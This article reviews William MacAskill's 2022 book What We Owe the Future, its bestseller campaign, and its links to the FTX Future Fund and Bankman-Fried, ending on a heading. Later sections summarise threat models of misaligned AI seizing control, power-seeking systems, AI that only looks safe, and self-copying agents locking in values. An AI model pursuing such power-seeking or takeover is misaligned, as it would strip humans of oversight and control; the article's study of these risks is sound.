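# What We Owe the Future: its 2022 launch and its ties to the FTX Future Fund

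## The book, the fund and the people who linked them

*What We Owe the Future* is a 2022 book by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. In the book he argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities today. Basic Books published it in the United States on 16 August 2022, and a British edition followed in September.

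That year MacAskill also advised the Future Fund, a grantmaker with longtermist aims. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. More than a million people lost money, and a jury later found Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud. Readers have some reason to discount the book if his fortune shaped it or paid for its success, but much less if MacAskill was simply both the book's author and an adviser to the fund.

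### The book's argument

MacAskill's case has three premises. Future people count morally as much as people alive today. There could be a great many of them, because humanity may survive for a very long time. And we can make their lives better, since the future could go very well or very badly and what we do now may affect which. The practical conclusions depend most on the third premise, because if nobody can predictably change how the far future goes, its size doesn't help us decide what to do now.

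The book has five parts. In the first, MacAskill sets out his premises and claims that people alive today have unusual power over what comes later. The second part is about changes in civilisation's course. He argues that moral progress is less inevitable than it looks (the abolition of slavery might not have happened) and warns of value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future for a very long time, perhaps indefinitely. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, could cause such a lock-in.

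The third part is about survival. MacAskill thinks the most severe extinction threats are engineered pathogens and misaligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. He thinks civilisation would probably recover from a collapse, and he worries about technological stagnation lasting centuries or longer. In the fourth part he argues that the end of humanity would be very bad, because he expects the future to be good on balance and counts it as a loss when people who would have had good lives never exist. In the last part he advises readers that their choice of career matters most, and that giving to effective organisations does far more good than changing what they buy. A very rich reader who accepted all of this would have good reason to set up something like the Future Fund.

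### The Future Fund

The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, FTX's philanthropic body, and launched publicly in late February 2022. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) promised grants and investments for ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to spend at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* gives the same range. The announcement applied both figures to 2022, although Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, describes a slower plan to spend $1 billion at $100 million a year.

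Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor. The announcement also credits major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, senior figures at FTX and at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. All four donors named at the launch took part in fraud, and Ellison, Wang and Singh later pleaded guilty to it.

The fund's interests included safe AI, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Its staff treated the first year as a test of ways to give money away quickly. They ran an open call, which drew about 1,700 applications, and a regranting programme, which gave outside people budgets for recommending grants that the fund then screened. When a reader asked why the fund mentioned only humanity, the reply was that non-human sentient beings count too, but that influencing humanity's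 trajectory is the main way anyone can benefit both humans and other sentient beings.

The launch announcement lists the team as Nick Beckstead (chief executive), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan, without distinguishing MacAskill from the others. He has since described his position as unpaid and part-time, and did so at length in an interview with Greenberg (2024), *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had already used that description in November of that year.

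MacAskill was an unpaid adviser, but what he told Greenberg about the work suggests he had a good deal of influence. He helped decide which projects to run, how much to put into AI, pandemics and nuclear war, whom to hire and how fast. Staff could bring him their problems with colleagues. He also pressed for the fund's name, because Bankman-Fried wanted everything to be called the FTX Foundation and MacAskill thought it a mistake to tie philanthropy to a company, particularly a crypto company. Yet he concedes that advising the fund and appearing on its website did more than anything else he did to link Bankman-Fried's name with effective altruism.

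### MacAskill and Bankman-Fried

MacAskill dates his first meeting with Bankman-Fried to 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill had recently co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, and was in Boston to give a talk. Over lunch they discussed earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job in order to donate much of the income. Six months later Bankman-Fried told him he had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street.

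TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) dates MacAskill's meeting with Bankman-Fried to 2013 and credits MacAskill with convincing him. "Convincing" may be a little strong, since MacAskill remembers that Bankman-Fried had been raised by consequentialist parents, was already active on a forum about utilitarian ethics, and was weighing earning to give against politics and journalism. MacAskill does accept that Bankman-Fried came into the movement through him.

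In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried started Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded. The firm was close to being an effective altruist project. According to TIME, the founders planned to donate half the profits, and the early capital came from two effective altruist donors: Luke Ding, who invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who lent $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether. Bankman-Fried meanwhile sat on the board of the Centre's US body.

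The partnership broke down within months. At a meeting in early April 2018, four Alameda executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out and said they would leave if he refused. He refused the next day. The four resigned, and about half of the firm's 30 employees left with them. The planning document for the meeting, which TIME reviewed, contains accusations against him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance.

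A person with knowledge of the discussions told Semafor that the Centre's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices that year and took no action. Bankman-Fried kept his board seat until 2019. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill writes that he asked an investor close to the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should leave the board, and that the investor saw no need. He says Bankman-Fried agreed to step down in mid-2019, as the Centre began to reform its board.

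MacAskill says he and Bankman-Fried were not in contact in 2020. He got back in touch early in 2021, once the scale of FTX's success was public, to ask whether Bankman-Fried still meant to give his money away. By the end of that year Beckstead was running the foundation, and MacAskill met both men to discuss its strategy. The advisory role began on a trial basis around January 2022, seven months before the book came out. He estimates that he and Bankman-Fried met alone about half a dozen times, always about philanthropy. He sounded warmer in public, calling himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" on a podcast in 2022. He also vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk.

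The arrangement ended on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, when MacAskill and four others resigned in an open letter (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to, and they condemned any deception by FTX's leaders.

### What MacAskill had heard about Alameda

TIME reported in March 2023 that at least three people had personally cautioned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. It based this on emails it had seen and on interviews with four people familiar with the conversations. The sources said MacAskill and Beckstead heard repeatedly that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had been caught lying, refused standard business practices and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. In one email, a senior figure in the movement wrote of raising concerns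 about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill, who dismissed them as "rumor". MacAskill declined to answer detailed questions at the time, citing an ongoing investigation.

MacAskill's account a year later only partly matches this. He agrees that he spoke to people who had left Alameda and were very unhappy. The complaints he lists in *Personal reflections on FTX* are that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and always inclined to double down. Dishonesty is not on the list, and a reader asked him about the omission. The two accounts contradict each other on the sexual allegations. MacAskill told Greenberg that he had heard no such allegations in connection with the split, and that he learned only in mid-2022 that Bankman-Fried had dated one person at the early firm.

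TIME has the better evidence on the question of honesty. It cites an email written at the time, although the public has only the magazine's summary of it. MacAskill was relying on his memory of conversations from about six years earlier, and in the interview he put the split in 2017, a year too early. The evidence is weaker for TIME's most damaging line, a statement by Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. Bouscal was waiting with Mac Aulay at an airport but was not on the call. MacAskill says that he later contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate. He also remembers it being about something else.

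The split did not put him off because he took it for a quarrel over whether the firm was well run and would make money. The people who left had expected Alameda to fail. When it and FTX prospered, he concluded that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that Bankman-Fried had matured, and he says several of them concluded the same. He points out that some former staff and investors with old grievances went on to advise the fund, take its grants or keep much of their savings on FTX. Several people who had left or cut back their investment checked a draft of his account and told him it was accurate.

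A commenter under the post objected that such behaviour proves nothing, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to money. That seems right about people who took grants, but less convincing about people who left their own savings on the exchange, since nobody was paying them to. Another commenter described separate warnings from late 2021, including a personal estimate of a 10% yearly risk that customers would lose funds. The commenter thought most of these warnings may never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

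None of this amounts to knowledge of the fraud. TIME reported that nobody who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 had warned of specific crimes, and prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019. A former employee notes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who quit in 2018 left before FTX existed, so they could not have seen how it dealt with Alameda. MacAskill says he had one real moment of doubt, in September 2022, when he learned that FTX was raising money in the Middle East. He asked Singh whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no.

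### The two inquiries

Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed the Centre and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. In December 2023, the group's *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the group, including its trustees, knew of the fraud. The group also repaid $26.8 million to the FTX estate, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

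Mintz worked for the organisation under investigation, and Effective Ventures did not publish the report, citing confidences and legal privilege. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding. The criminal trial offers better support. Halperin (2023), who led the Mintz team, points out that Ellison, Wang and Singh all testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew about the fraud. All three were cooperating with prosecutors and stood to gain by naming anyone else, so the fact that they did not name the fund's staff is some evidence that the staff did not know.

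The published finding does not address the earlier warnings, however. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of crime was not the only concern, and critics still complain, in pieces such as *We need an independent investigation*, that what leaders have said differs from what reporters found.

The Charity Commission, the UK's charity regulator, examined how the group's British charity was run. In its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity's money after the collapse. It was more critical of the period before the collapse. Two trustees had FTX connections, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, descriptions that fit Beckstead and MacAskill. The Commission found it unclear at any given time whether they were acting for the charity or the foundation.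 Until October 2022, the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The Commission found no evidence that a conflict had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Both men resigned during the inquiry.

MacAskill has since written that his roles as a trustee, an adviser to the fund and the movement's best-known advocate interfered with one another after FTX collapsed. He held all three roles while promoting the book in August 2022, but this overlap was outside the scope of both inquiries.

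## The launch campaign and who paid for it

MacAskill began promoting the book on 30 March 2022, four and a half months before publication, by asking readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to preorder it. He wanted the launch to spread longtermism well beyond the effective altruism movement, and he thought a place on the New York Times bestseller list would do a lot to get journalists and other influential people talking. He hoped the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals.

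### Pre-orders and the bestseller list

Many bestseller lists count pre-orders as first-week sales, so months of campaigning can give a book that would otherwise sell slowly and steadily one week good enough for the list. On a page titled What We Owe The Future, the campaign team explained that many readers choose books from the list and that authors on it get more press. The team cited a 2004 study in which appearing on the list raised first-year sales by 13 or 14 percent on average, and by 57 percent for first-time authors. The lower figure is the relevant one for MacAskill, who had already published *Doing Good Better*.

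Booksellers also watch early orders. MacAskill feared that Amazon and Barnes & Noble would see "just another philosophy book", stock few copies and do little to sell them. Amazon had run out of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI, after Elon Musk tweeted about it. The team asked supporters to buy hardcovers rather than Kindle copies, because the hardcover bestseller list gets more attention, and offered eight randomly chosen buyers a video call with MacAskill. A second push, for the general public, was due to start in mid-June.

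The team knew that bulk orders could be a problem. Before the launch it asked for "organic" sales, meaning orders of 20 or fewer copies from individual accounts, and it left large giveaways for later. One supporter suggested a two-day trip to FTX's campus and dinner with MacAskill, Bankman-Fried and Beckstead as a prize for anyone who bought more than 25 copies. Others replied that bulk orders don't help with the rankings. Nothing suggests the campaign took up the idea.

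The campaign got the book onto the New York Times hardcover nonfiction bestseller list, where it ranked seventh for the week ending 20 August (*New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers*, 2022) and tenth a week later. In Britain, the publisher could call it a Sunday Times bestseller.

The newspaper also put a dagger beside the title, which indicates that some shops had reported bulk orders. A member of the campaign team said that MacAskill was doing a couple of events with large purchases for attendees, and that several university groups had placed big orders for autumn reading groups. The team had encouraged early sales so that the publisher would print enough copies. She said the bulk purchases were a minority of sales. A reader asked whether that meant nearly half or 1 percent, but did not get a figure.

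### How many copies it sold

The sales data give some idea of how much the bulk orders could have mattered. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022) uses figures from BookScan, which tracks print sales in the United States. It lists 2,597 copies of *What We Owe the Future* sold in the week ending 27 August and 14,013 in the year to that date. Jared Kushner's White House memoir sold 46,368 copies in the same week.

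About 11,400 of MacAskill's copies must therefore have sold earlier, most presumably as pre-orders. Yet the book is missing from the Publishers Weekly top 25 for launch week, where 11,400 sales would have put it second. Senator Tim Scott's memoir has a similar gap, with about 16,000 copies sold before it first made the list. Publishers Weekly may have left out books with heavy bulk sales, or shops may have sent out many copies before the official date.

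The New York Times list isn't a simple count of copies either. Peggy Rowe's *Vacuuming in the Nude* came first on BookScan in launch week, with 14,693 copies, but only eleventh in the newspaper. The two books just above MacAskill's, by Viola Davis and Rinker Buck, had BookScan sales of 2,663 and 3,057. So in late August about 3,000 copies could be enough for the top ten, and a well-organised group of supporters could buy that many. But MacAskill's book stayed in the top ten in its second week, after most of the pre-orders had been counted, so it had some demand of its own.

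### Press coverage and endorsements

One reader kept a list of the launch coverage and by 23 September had counted 21 podcast appearances, 32 articles and 8 other items. The podcasts included those of Ezra Klein, Sam Harris, Tim Ferriss and Tyler Cowen. Gideon Lewis-Kraus spent several days with MacAskill and wrote a 10,000-word profile of him for the New Yorker, and TIME ran a profile by Naina Bajekal. MacAskill also appeared on *The Daily Show*.

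These totals overstate independent interest in the book. MacAskill wrote or co-wrote at least six of the articles, which are essays for the New York Times, the BBC, Foreign Affairs, the Atlantic, the Washington Post and Big Think. One of the podcasts belongs to 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded. The list also includes hostile pieces, but few philosophers get this much attention for a book.

Some endorsements came from people outside philosophy. The American publisher's page, Hachette Book Group's *What We Owe the Future*, carries praise from Klein. The British blurb, reproduced in Ivybridge Bookshop's *What We Owe The Future*, quotes the actor Stephen Fry and the historian Rutger Bregman, who called the book "a monumental event".

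The most widely noticed endorsement came from Musk, who recommended the book on Twitter in August as "a close match for my philosophy". Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the longtermist movement and is now one of its harshest critics, saw the tweet as a result of years spent courting billionaires. *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022) described the whole launch as a "media blitz" for an ideology whose stranger parts MacAskill had left out. Torres's main example is the possibility of vast numbers of digital people living in simulations. MacAskill had said on Reddit that he wanted to discuss digital minds but ran out of space, but Torres guessed that he feared putting readers off.

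### The messages to Musk

MacAskill had contacted Musk on Bankman-Fried's behalf months before that tweet. On 29 March 2022, the day before he announced pre-orders, MacAskill texted Musk about a poll Musk had posted about Twitter and free speech. According to Forkast, he introduced Bankman-Fried as "my collaborator". He said Bankman-Fried had been interested for some time in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world", and proposed a joint effort.

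*Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) reports that Musk then asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $24 billion and said he could contribute $1 billion to $3 billion easily, $3 billion to $8 billion possibly, and up to $15 billion with outside financing. Musk also asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill said he did, and that the two men shared a wish to make "the long-term future of humanity go well".

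Musk and Bankman-Fried did not reach a deal, and Bankman-Fried was not among the investors in Musk's filing that May. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reports that the two spoke by phone and that Bankman-Fried then backed away, although Musk's texts give the impression that Musk dismissed him.

MacAskill discussed sums in the billions and personally vouched for Bankman-Fried, which was more than putting two people in touch, as his defenders have described it. He was advising Bankman-Fried on philanthropy at the time, but this was a business deal. He also offered Bankman-Fried's longtermism as a reason to trust him, which looked very unwise after the fraud was exposed. However, nothing in the published messages connects Bankman-Fried to the book or concerns its promotion, and the pre-order announcement a day later looks like a coincidence.

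Readers in August knew none of this because the texts came out only in the last week of September, during the pretrial exchange of evidence in Twitter's lawsuit to make Musk complete the purchase. Most of the launch coverage had already appeared by then.

### Open Philanthropy's grants and the $10 million claim

The documented money for the book came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist work that is now called Coefficient Giving. Its wealth comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave $75,617 to the American arm of Effective Ventures to reimburse student organisers who bought copies for reading groups and club events, and $37,128 to the British arm for the same purpose. It also gave Michael West $80,500 for an essay contest on the book, covering prizes, copies, marketing and payments to judges. The three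 grants total about $193,000.

At the American list price of $30, the first grant would pay for roughly 2,500 copies. That is about 18 percent of the BookScan total for late August, if the groups spent all the money by then and BookScan counted every copy. So it is believable that bulk purchases were a minority, as the campaign team said. But 2,500 copies is nearly as many as the book sold in its second week. If many of those orders counted towards launch week, they could have moved the book several places up the list.

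Torres (2022) put the book's promotional budget far higher, at roughly $10 million, in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Elsewhere Torres made a weaker claim, based on an anonymous person said to have direct knowledge. According to this source, MacAskill had hired several public relations firms, one of them at $12,000 a month, and his team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million. The source said this was possible partly because of Moskovitz's support.

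The $10 million figure was a ceiling that someone had suggested, not a budget or a record of spending. Sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that hiring one firm for six months at $12,000 a month costs $72,000. At that rate, five firms would cost $360,000, and it would take nearly 140 to use up $10 million. Spending the full amount would also have meant paying more than $700 for every copy that BookScan had counted by late August.

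This doesn't prove the source wrong. Advertising can cost far more than publicists, and MacAskill's team cared more about reaching future philanthropists and officials than about earning back its costs from sales. A team might well discuss a very high limit and then spend a small fraction of it. In a comment below the Bulletin article, a member of the book's team complained at length about another of Torres's claims, that MacAskill had never consulted five of the experts he thanked. The team member said that the team had contacted four of the five, and that one person it approached had no time to give advice and was thanked by mistake. The team member did not mention the $10 million, but that doesn't show the figure is true.

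Even if true, the claim is weak evidence of a tie to FTX, because the only donor mentioned is Moskovitz. The word "partly" allows for other donors, and Bankman-Fried could have been one of them, but Torres's source did not say so.

### Money from Bankman-Fried

No Future Fund grant for the book is publicly known, but the fund did pay for related work. In its June 2022 update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed $900,000 for the Effective Ideas Blog Prize, which rewarded writing that would encourage broader public discussion of effective altruism and longtermism. It also listed $400,000 for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel whose video about improving the future a million years from now appears in the reader's list of launch coverage. A $76,000 regrant in July paid for a research assistant, editor, equipment and travel for a podcaster whose show covers subjects including existential risk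 and the long-term future.

These grants helped build an audience for the book's ideas, and MacAskill was advising the fund when it made them. But they would have made sense even if he had never written a book, because spreading longtermism was part of the fund's purpose and a blog prize rewards many writers.

The fund openly paid for at least one book, giving a $150,000 regrant for the memoir of Moncef Slaoui, who had directed Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. That makes the lack of a listed grant for MacAskill's book slightly stronger evidence that the fund didn't pay for it. But MacAskill advised the fund, so a grant to him would have been an obvious conflict of interest, and the staff said they screened regrants for conflicts. They had good reason to keep the book off their list, whether or not the fund's money helped it in other ways.

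Such help could have come through Effective Ventures. The group handled Open Philanthropy's money for student copies, and FTX and its foundation were funding the group in the same year. A grant for an organisation's general costs can pay for staff time on a book without mentioning the book. The Future Fund had also given $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another longtermist grantmaker, to distribute as it saw fit. The June update covers only the first four months of grants, and the grant pages it links to list only grants the fund had made public.

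Some Bankman-Fried money also went to the press. Vox has disclosed that the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, Building a Stronger Future, awarded a grant in August 2022 to Future Perfect, Vox's section on effective altruist themes. The grant was for a 2023 reporting project, which Vox paused after FTX's collapse. In the month of the launch, Vox was covering a book by one of Bankman-Fried's advisers while accepting his family's money. It would be hard to show that the grant changed the coverage. Dylan Matthews wrote about the movement's growth and Kelsey Piper defended its attention to the future, but Vox also published a critical article by Sigal Samuel on the movement's most controversial ideas.

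The largest gap in the public record is the cost of the campaign. No public accounts show what MacAskill's team paid its publicists, how much of the promotion Basic Books covered, or whose donations paid the salaries of the people who ran the launch. Donors spent at least the $193,000 that came from Open Philanthropy, and Bankman-Fried may have provided none of the rest or a substantial part of it.

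## How the book's priorities and AI chapters compare with the fund's grants

The book and the totals of the fund's early grants are public, unlike the campaign's accounts. If MacAskill's ideas steered Bankman-Fried's money, the grants should resemble the book, especially where it departs from what other longtermists were writing in 2022. AI is a good place to start because MacAskill and the head of the fund both gave numerical estimates about it.

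### How AGI could lock in values

MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may "cool, set, and become much harder to change". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022) calls three claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity.

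One of MacAskill's historical examples is China, where many schools of thought competed during the Warring States period. The Qin rulers burned books and executed scholars. Under the Han dynasty, Confucians rose to high office, and Confucianism became the philosophy of government. Such dominance can last for many centuries, but it can also end, because rulers die, their successors think differently, and outsiders conquer their states.

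AGI could remove each of those causes of change. People would first give AGI systems their values. MacAskill says they could do this by building agents with goals close to their own, specifying exactly what future they want, or "uploading" themselves, which means running a human mind as software. Because software can be copied almost perfectly, such an agent could keep back-ups and outlive any machine it ran on. It could also hand over to an identical copy instead of having to trust an heir, as an emperor does.

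The last step is to get rid of rivals. MacAskill cites economic models in which growth accelerates once AI can replace human workers, since the number of AI workers could rise much faster than the human population. The first country or company to make that switch might pull far ahead. He thinks conquest may be the most likely way for one value system to become dominant, and after that nobody with different values would be able to dislodge it.

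For the details, MacAskill refers readers to *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which argues that AGI would make it feasible to build very long-lived institutions pursuing any of a wide variety of goals. The outcome would then depend on who was in charge early on. MacAskill proposes preserving several value systems and, ideally, holding a "long reflection", a safe period of perhaps centuries in which people work out what a good society is before they do anything irreversible.

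Robin Hanson, an economist who agreed with most of the book, criticized this part on launch day in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He points out that firms, cities and nations are more or less immortal and still change their values, and that software "rots". He thinks the argument works only if a single AI very quickly outstrips everyone else, which he doubts. He also thinks any central power strong enough to enforce a long reflection could itself lock in values.

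The comparison with firms and nations seems to me a weak objection only if most of their changes come from turnover, which copying would end.

His point about software is harder to answer. An AGI that keeps learning might drift from its original goals, and nobody has shown how to keep those goals stable for a thousand years.

### Takeover, stagnation and MacAskill's odds

MacAskill discusses takeover by misaligned AI in the same chapter as lock-in. He separates it from other extinction risks because AI systems that seized control would continue some form of civilisation, and the question would be what form it took and how good it was.

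The book also presents AI as a possible way out of technological stagnation. MacAskill argues that discoveries are getting harder to make, noting that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen a little. If progress stalled, humanity might spend centuries with dangerous weapons and no better technology to protect itself. In his example, a 90 percent chance of stagnation lasting two centuries and a 10 percent chance of it lasting ten thousand years give an expected length of more than a thousand years. AGI could do the research that people no longer could, which is partly why he writes "I just don't know" about whether speeding up AI would be good or bad.

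MacAskill gives most of his probability estimates in a single note, which appears in full in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*. For the world economy up to 2100, he gives 35 percent to stagnation, 30 percent to faster growth, 25 percent to growth at the present rate and 10 percent to a catastrophe that kills billions. He puts AI takeover this century at around 3 percent, value lock-in at more than 10 percent, and the end of civilisation by other means at between 0.1 and 1 percent. He warns that he will probably disagree with several of these numbers by the time the book is out.

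The note gives no date for AGI. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Eli Lifland (2022) adds the 30 percent for faster growth to the 3 percent for takeover and infers that MacAskill gave transformative AI about a one-in-three chance by 2100. This inference is rough because growth could speed up for reasons other than AI.

MacAskill also writes that he worries much more about bad human values becoming permanent than about misaligned AI. He expects the future to be worth less than 1 percent of the best one humanity could achieve, so he sees over a hundred times more to gain from improving it than from making it last.

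### Where the money went

By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. All of them were made before the book was published, so its public reception can't have influenced them, although MacAskill could have. The table compares the book's main subjects with the areas and totals in the Future Fund's June update. The last column excludes grants made through regranting or the open call.

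| Subject in the book | The fund's area | Grants | Money | Share of money | Staff-led grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral change and lock-in | Values and Reflective Processes | 13 | $3 million | 2% | 3 |
| AI lock-in and takeover | Artificial Intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 15% | 1 |
| Pandemics and collapse | Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% | 3 |
| Great-power war | Great Power Relations | 6 | $2 million | 2% | 0 |
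| Stagnation | Economic Growth | 9 | $7 million | 5% | 3 |
| Building a movement | Effective Altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% | 10 |

Every main subject in the book has a matching area among the fund's grants, but the proportions differ. Moral change and lock-in take up much of the book, while the matching area got 2 percent of the money. MacAskill thought stagnation was the most likely path for the century, and economic growth got 5 percent. He wrote that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers, yet the fund made only six grants on relations between them. Its $15 million for Longview was partly for work on nuclear weapons policy, so it spent somewhat more on preventing war than those six grants. MacAskill also recommends clean energy, which had no area of its own.

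A fund may spend little on a cause it considers important, because it can only pay for projects that exist. MacAskill concedes in his notes that it is often less clear how to make progress on improving values than on preventing disasters.

AI received the most grants, 76, but ranked third in money. Regrantors proposed 60 of them, many small, such as $42,600 for one researcher's salary and computing. The staff-led grants, which total $73 million, more than half of all the money, are better evidence of what MacAskill's colleagues wanted. Subtracting the other two streams leaves one staff-led AI grant of about $4 million, compared with roughly $17 million for biorisk and $24 million for effective altruism.

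Most of the AI projects that the staff chose to describe aimed to make systems safe and controllable. They included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. The projects barely addressed MacAskill's greater fear, that people would use obedient AI to entrench bad values.

The large sum for effective altruism fits the book better. MacAskill says in his notes that because so much is still unknown, he favours building a movement of careful, altruistic people. But he also concludes from this uncertainty that it may be better to build up resources for later decades than to act at once, whereas the fund was in more of a hurry to spend.

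Some of the overlap is unsurprising, because AI and pandemics were already leading concerns for longtermists. Economic growth was a less common choice. A reader of the launch announcement called it a slight deviation from the movement's norm and asked how it ranked. The FTX Future Fund staff replied that they had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological threats. They said the list of areas was in no particular order and that they disagreed among themselves about how to rank them.

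### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022, five weeks after the book's release, the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to people who could change its views on AI. Beckstead said that hundreds of millions of dollars could depend on judgments that outsiders had barely examined, and acknowledged that the whole concern might be "a misguided sideshow". The fund mainly worried that humans might lose control to AI systems with undesirable objectives, or that people with an edge in AI might gain enormous power and do lasting damage. The second worry is close to MacAskill's fear of lock-in.

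The announcement gave Beckstead's own odds, which he said did not necessarily represent the team's:

| Question | Beckstead's odds | Lower prize threshold | Upper prize threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Anyone whose published analysis moved one of these numbers to a threshold would win $500,000. The top prize was for moving the first or third number below 3 percent or above 75 percent. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for the best new reference work or critique, and at least six smaller awards. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, could award money if they thought the staff had wrongly rejected an entry.

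Beckstead's odds of AGI this century were almost twice those that Lifland inferred for MacAskill. Beckstead said his probability per year fell by about half between 2022 and 2100, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying that by his 15 percent gives about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, double MacAskill's figure for takeover in the whole century. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, had clearly not just borrowed numbers from his adviser MacAskill. Three days before the bankruptcy, one reader suggested that MacAskill's odds might be low enough to win a prize if he were eligible.

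After FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note saying the fund was very unlikely to pay. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller contest in place of the fund's, with $225,000 in prizes for six winners, partly to encourage people who had already started an entry to share it.

### Lifland's criticism

Lifland, who forecasts with a group called Samotsvety, thought MacAskill had AI risk far too low and stagnation far too high. His own estimate for a misaligned takeover this century was 35 percent. He reached it by multiplying six probabilities:

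- Developers can build AI capable of planning and gaining power by 2100 (80 percent).
- They have strong incentives to use it (85 percent).
- Making it safe is much harder than making it look safe (75 percent).
- Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage (90 percent).
- Together they permanently disempower humanity (80 percent).
- The result is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

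Lifland lowered his published figure from 40 percent after a reader noticed that he had multiplied his six probabilities incorrectly. Another reader found it suspicious that his answers to six such different questions all fell between 75 and 95 percent. The result is sensitive to these answers, and lowering each by ten percentage points gives 16 percent, which is still five times MacAskill's estimate. Samotsvety's combined forecast was 25 percent.

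Lifland estimated a 5 percent chance of stagnation, compared with MacAskill's 35 percent. Most of this gap also comes from their different expectations about AI. Lifland saw an 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, which leaves at most a 20 percent chance of a century of stagnation. He also expected that a country facing stagnation would try other technologies, such as genetic enhancement.

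His remaining complaint was that MacAskill had hidden his priorities in an endnote. People might join the movement because of the book, discover that many members put AI far above everything else, and feel "bait-and-switched". He preferred to give promising students *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by MacAskill's colleague Toby Ord. By dollar amount, though, the fund's grants in its first few months look more like MacAskill's wide spread of concerns than like the priorities of a movement that put AI far ahead.

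MacAskill replied on 6 September. He called the review constructive but said he was too overloaded to engage with it fully, and he didn't defend his numbers. He had explained elsewhere that he expected AI to help with safety research and governments to slow down dangerous technology, and that he was not convinced that alignment is extremely hard. He also said that he, like most people working on existential risk, thought the large majority of it came from AI. But AI risk did poorly when researchers tested messages on the public, and he was writing for readers who doubted that anyone could improve the far future at all. He said a book for effective altruists would have had "a lot more on AI". The number of pages he gave a subject is therefore a poor measure of how much money he would have given it.

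### MacAskill's later work on AI

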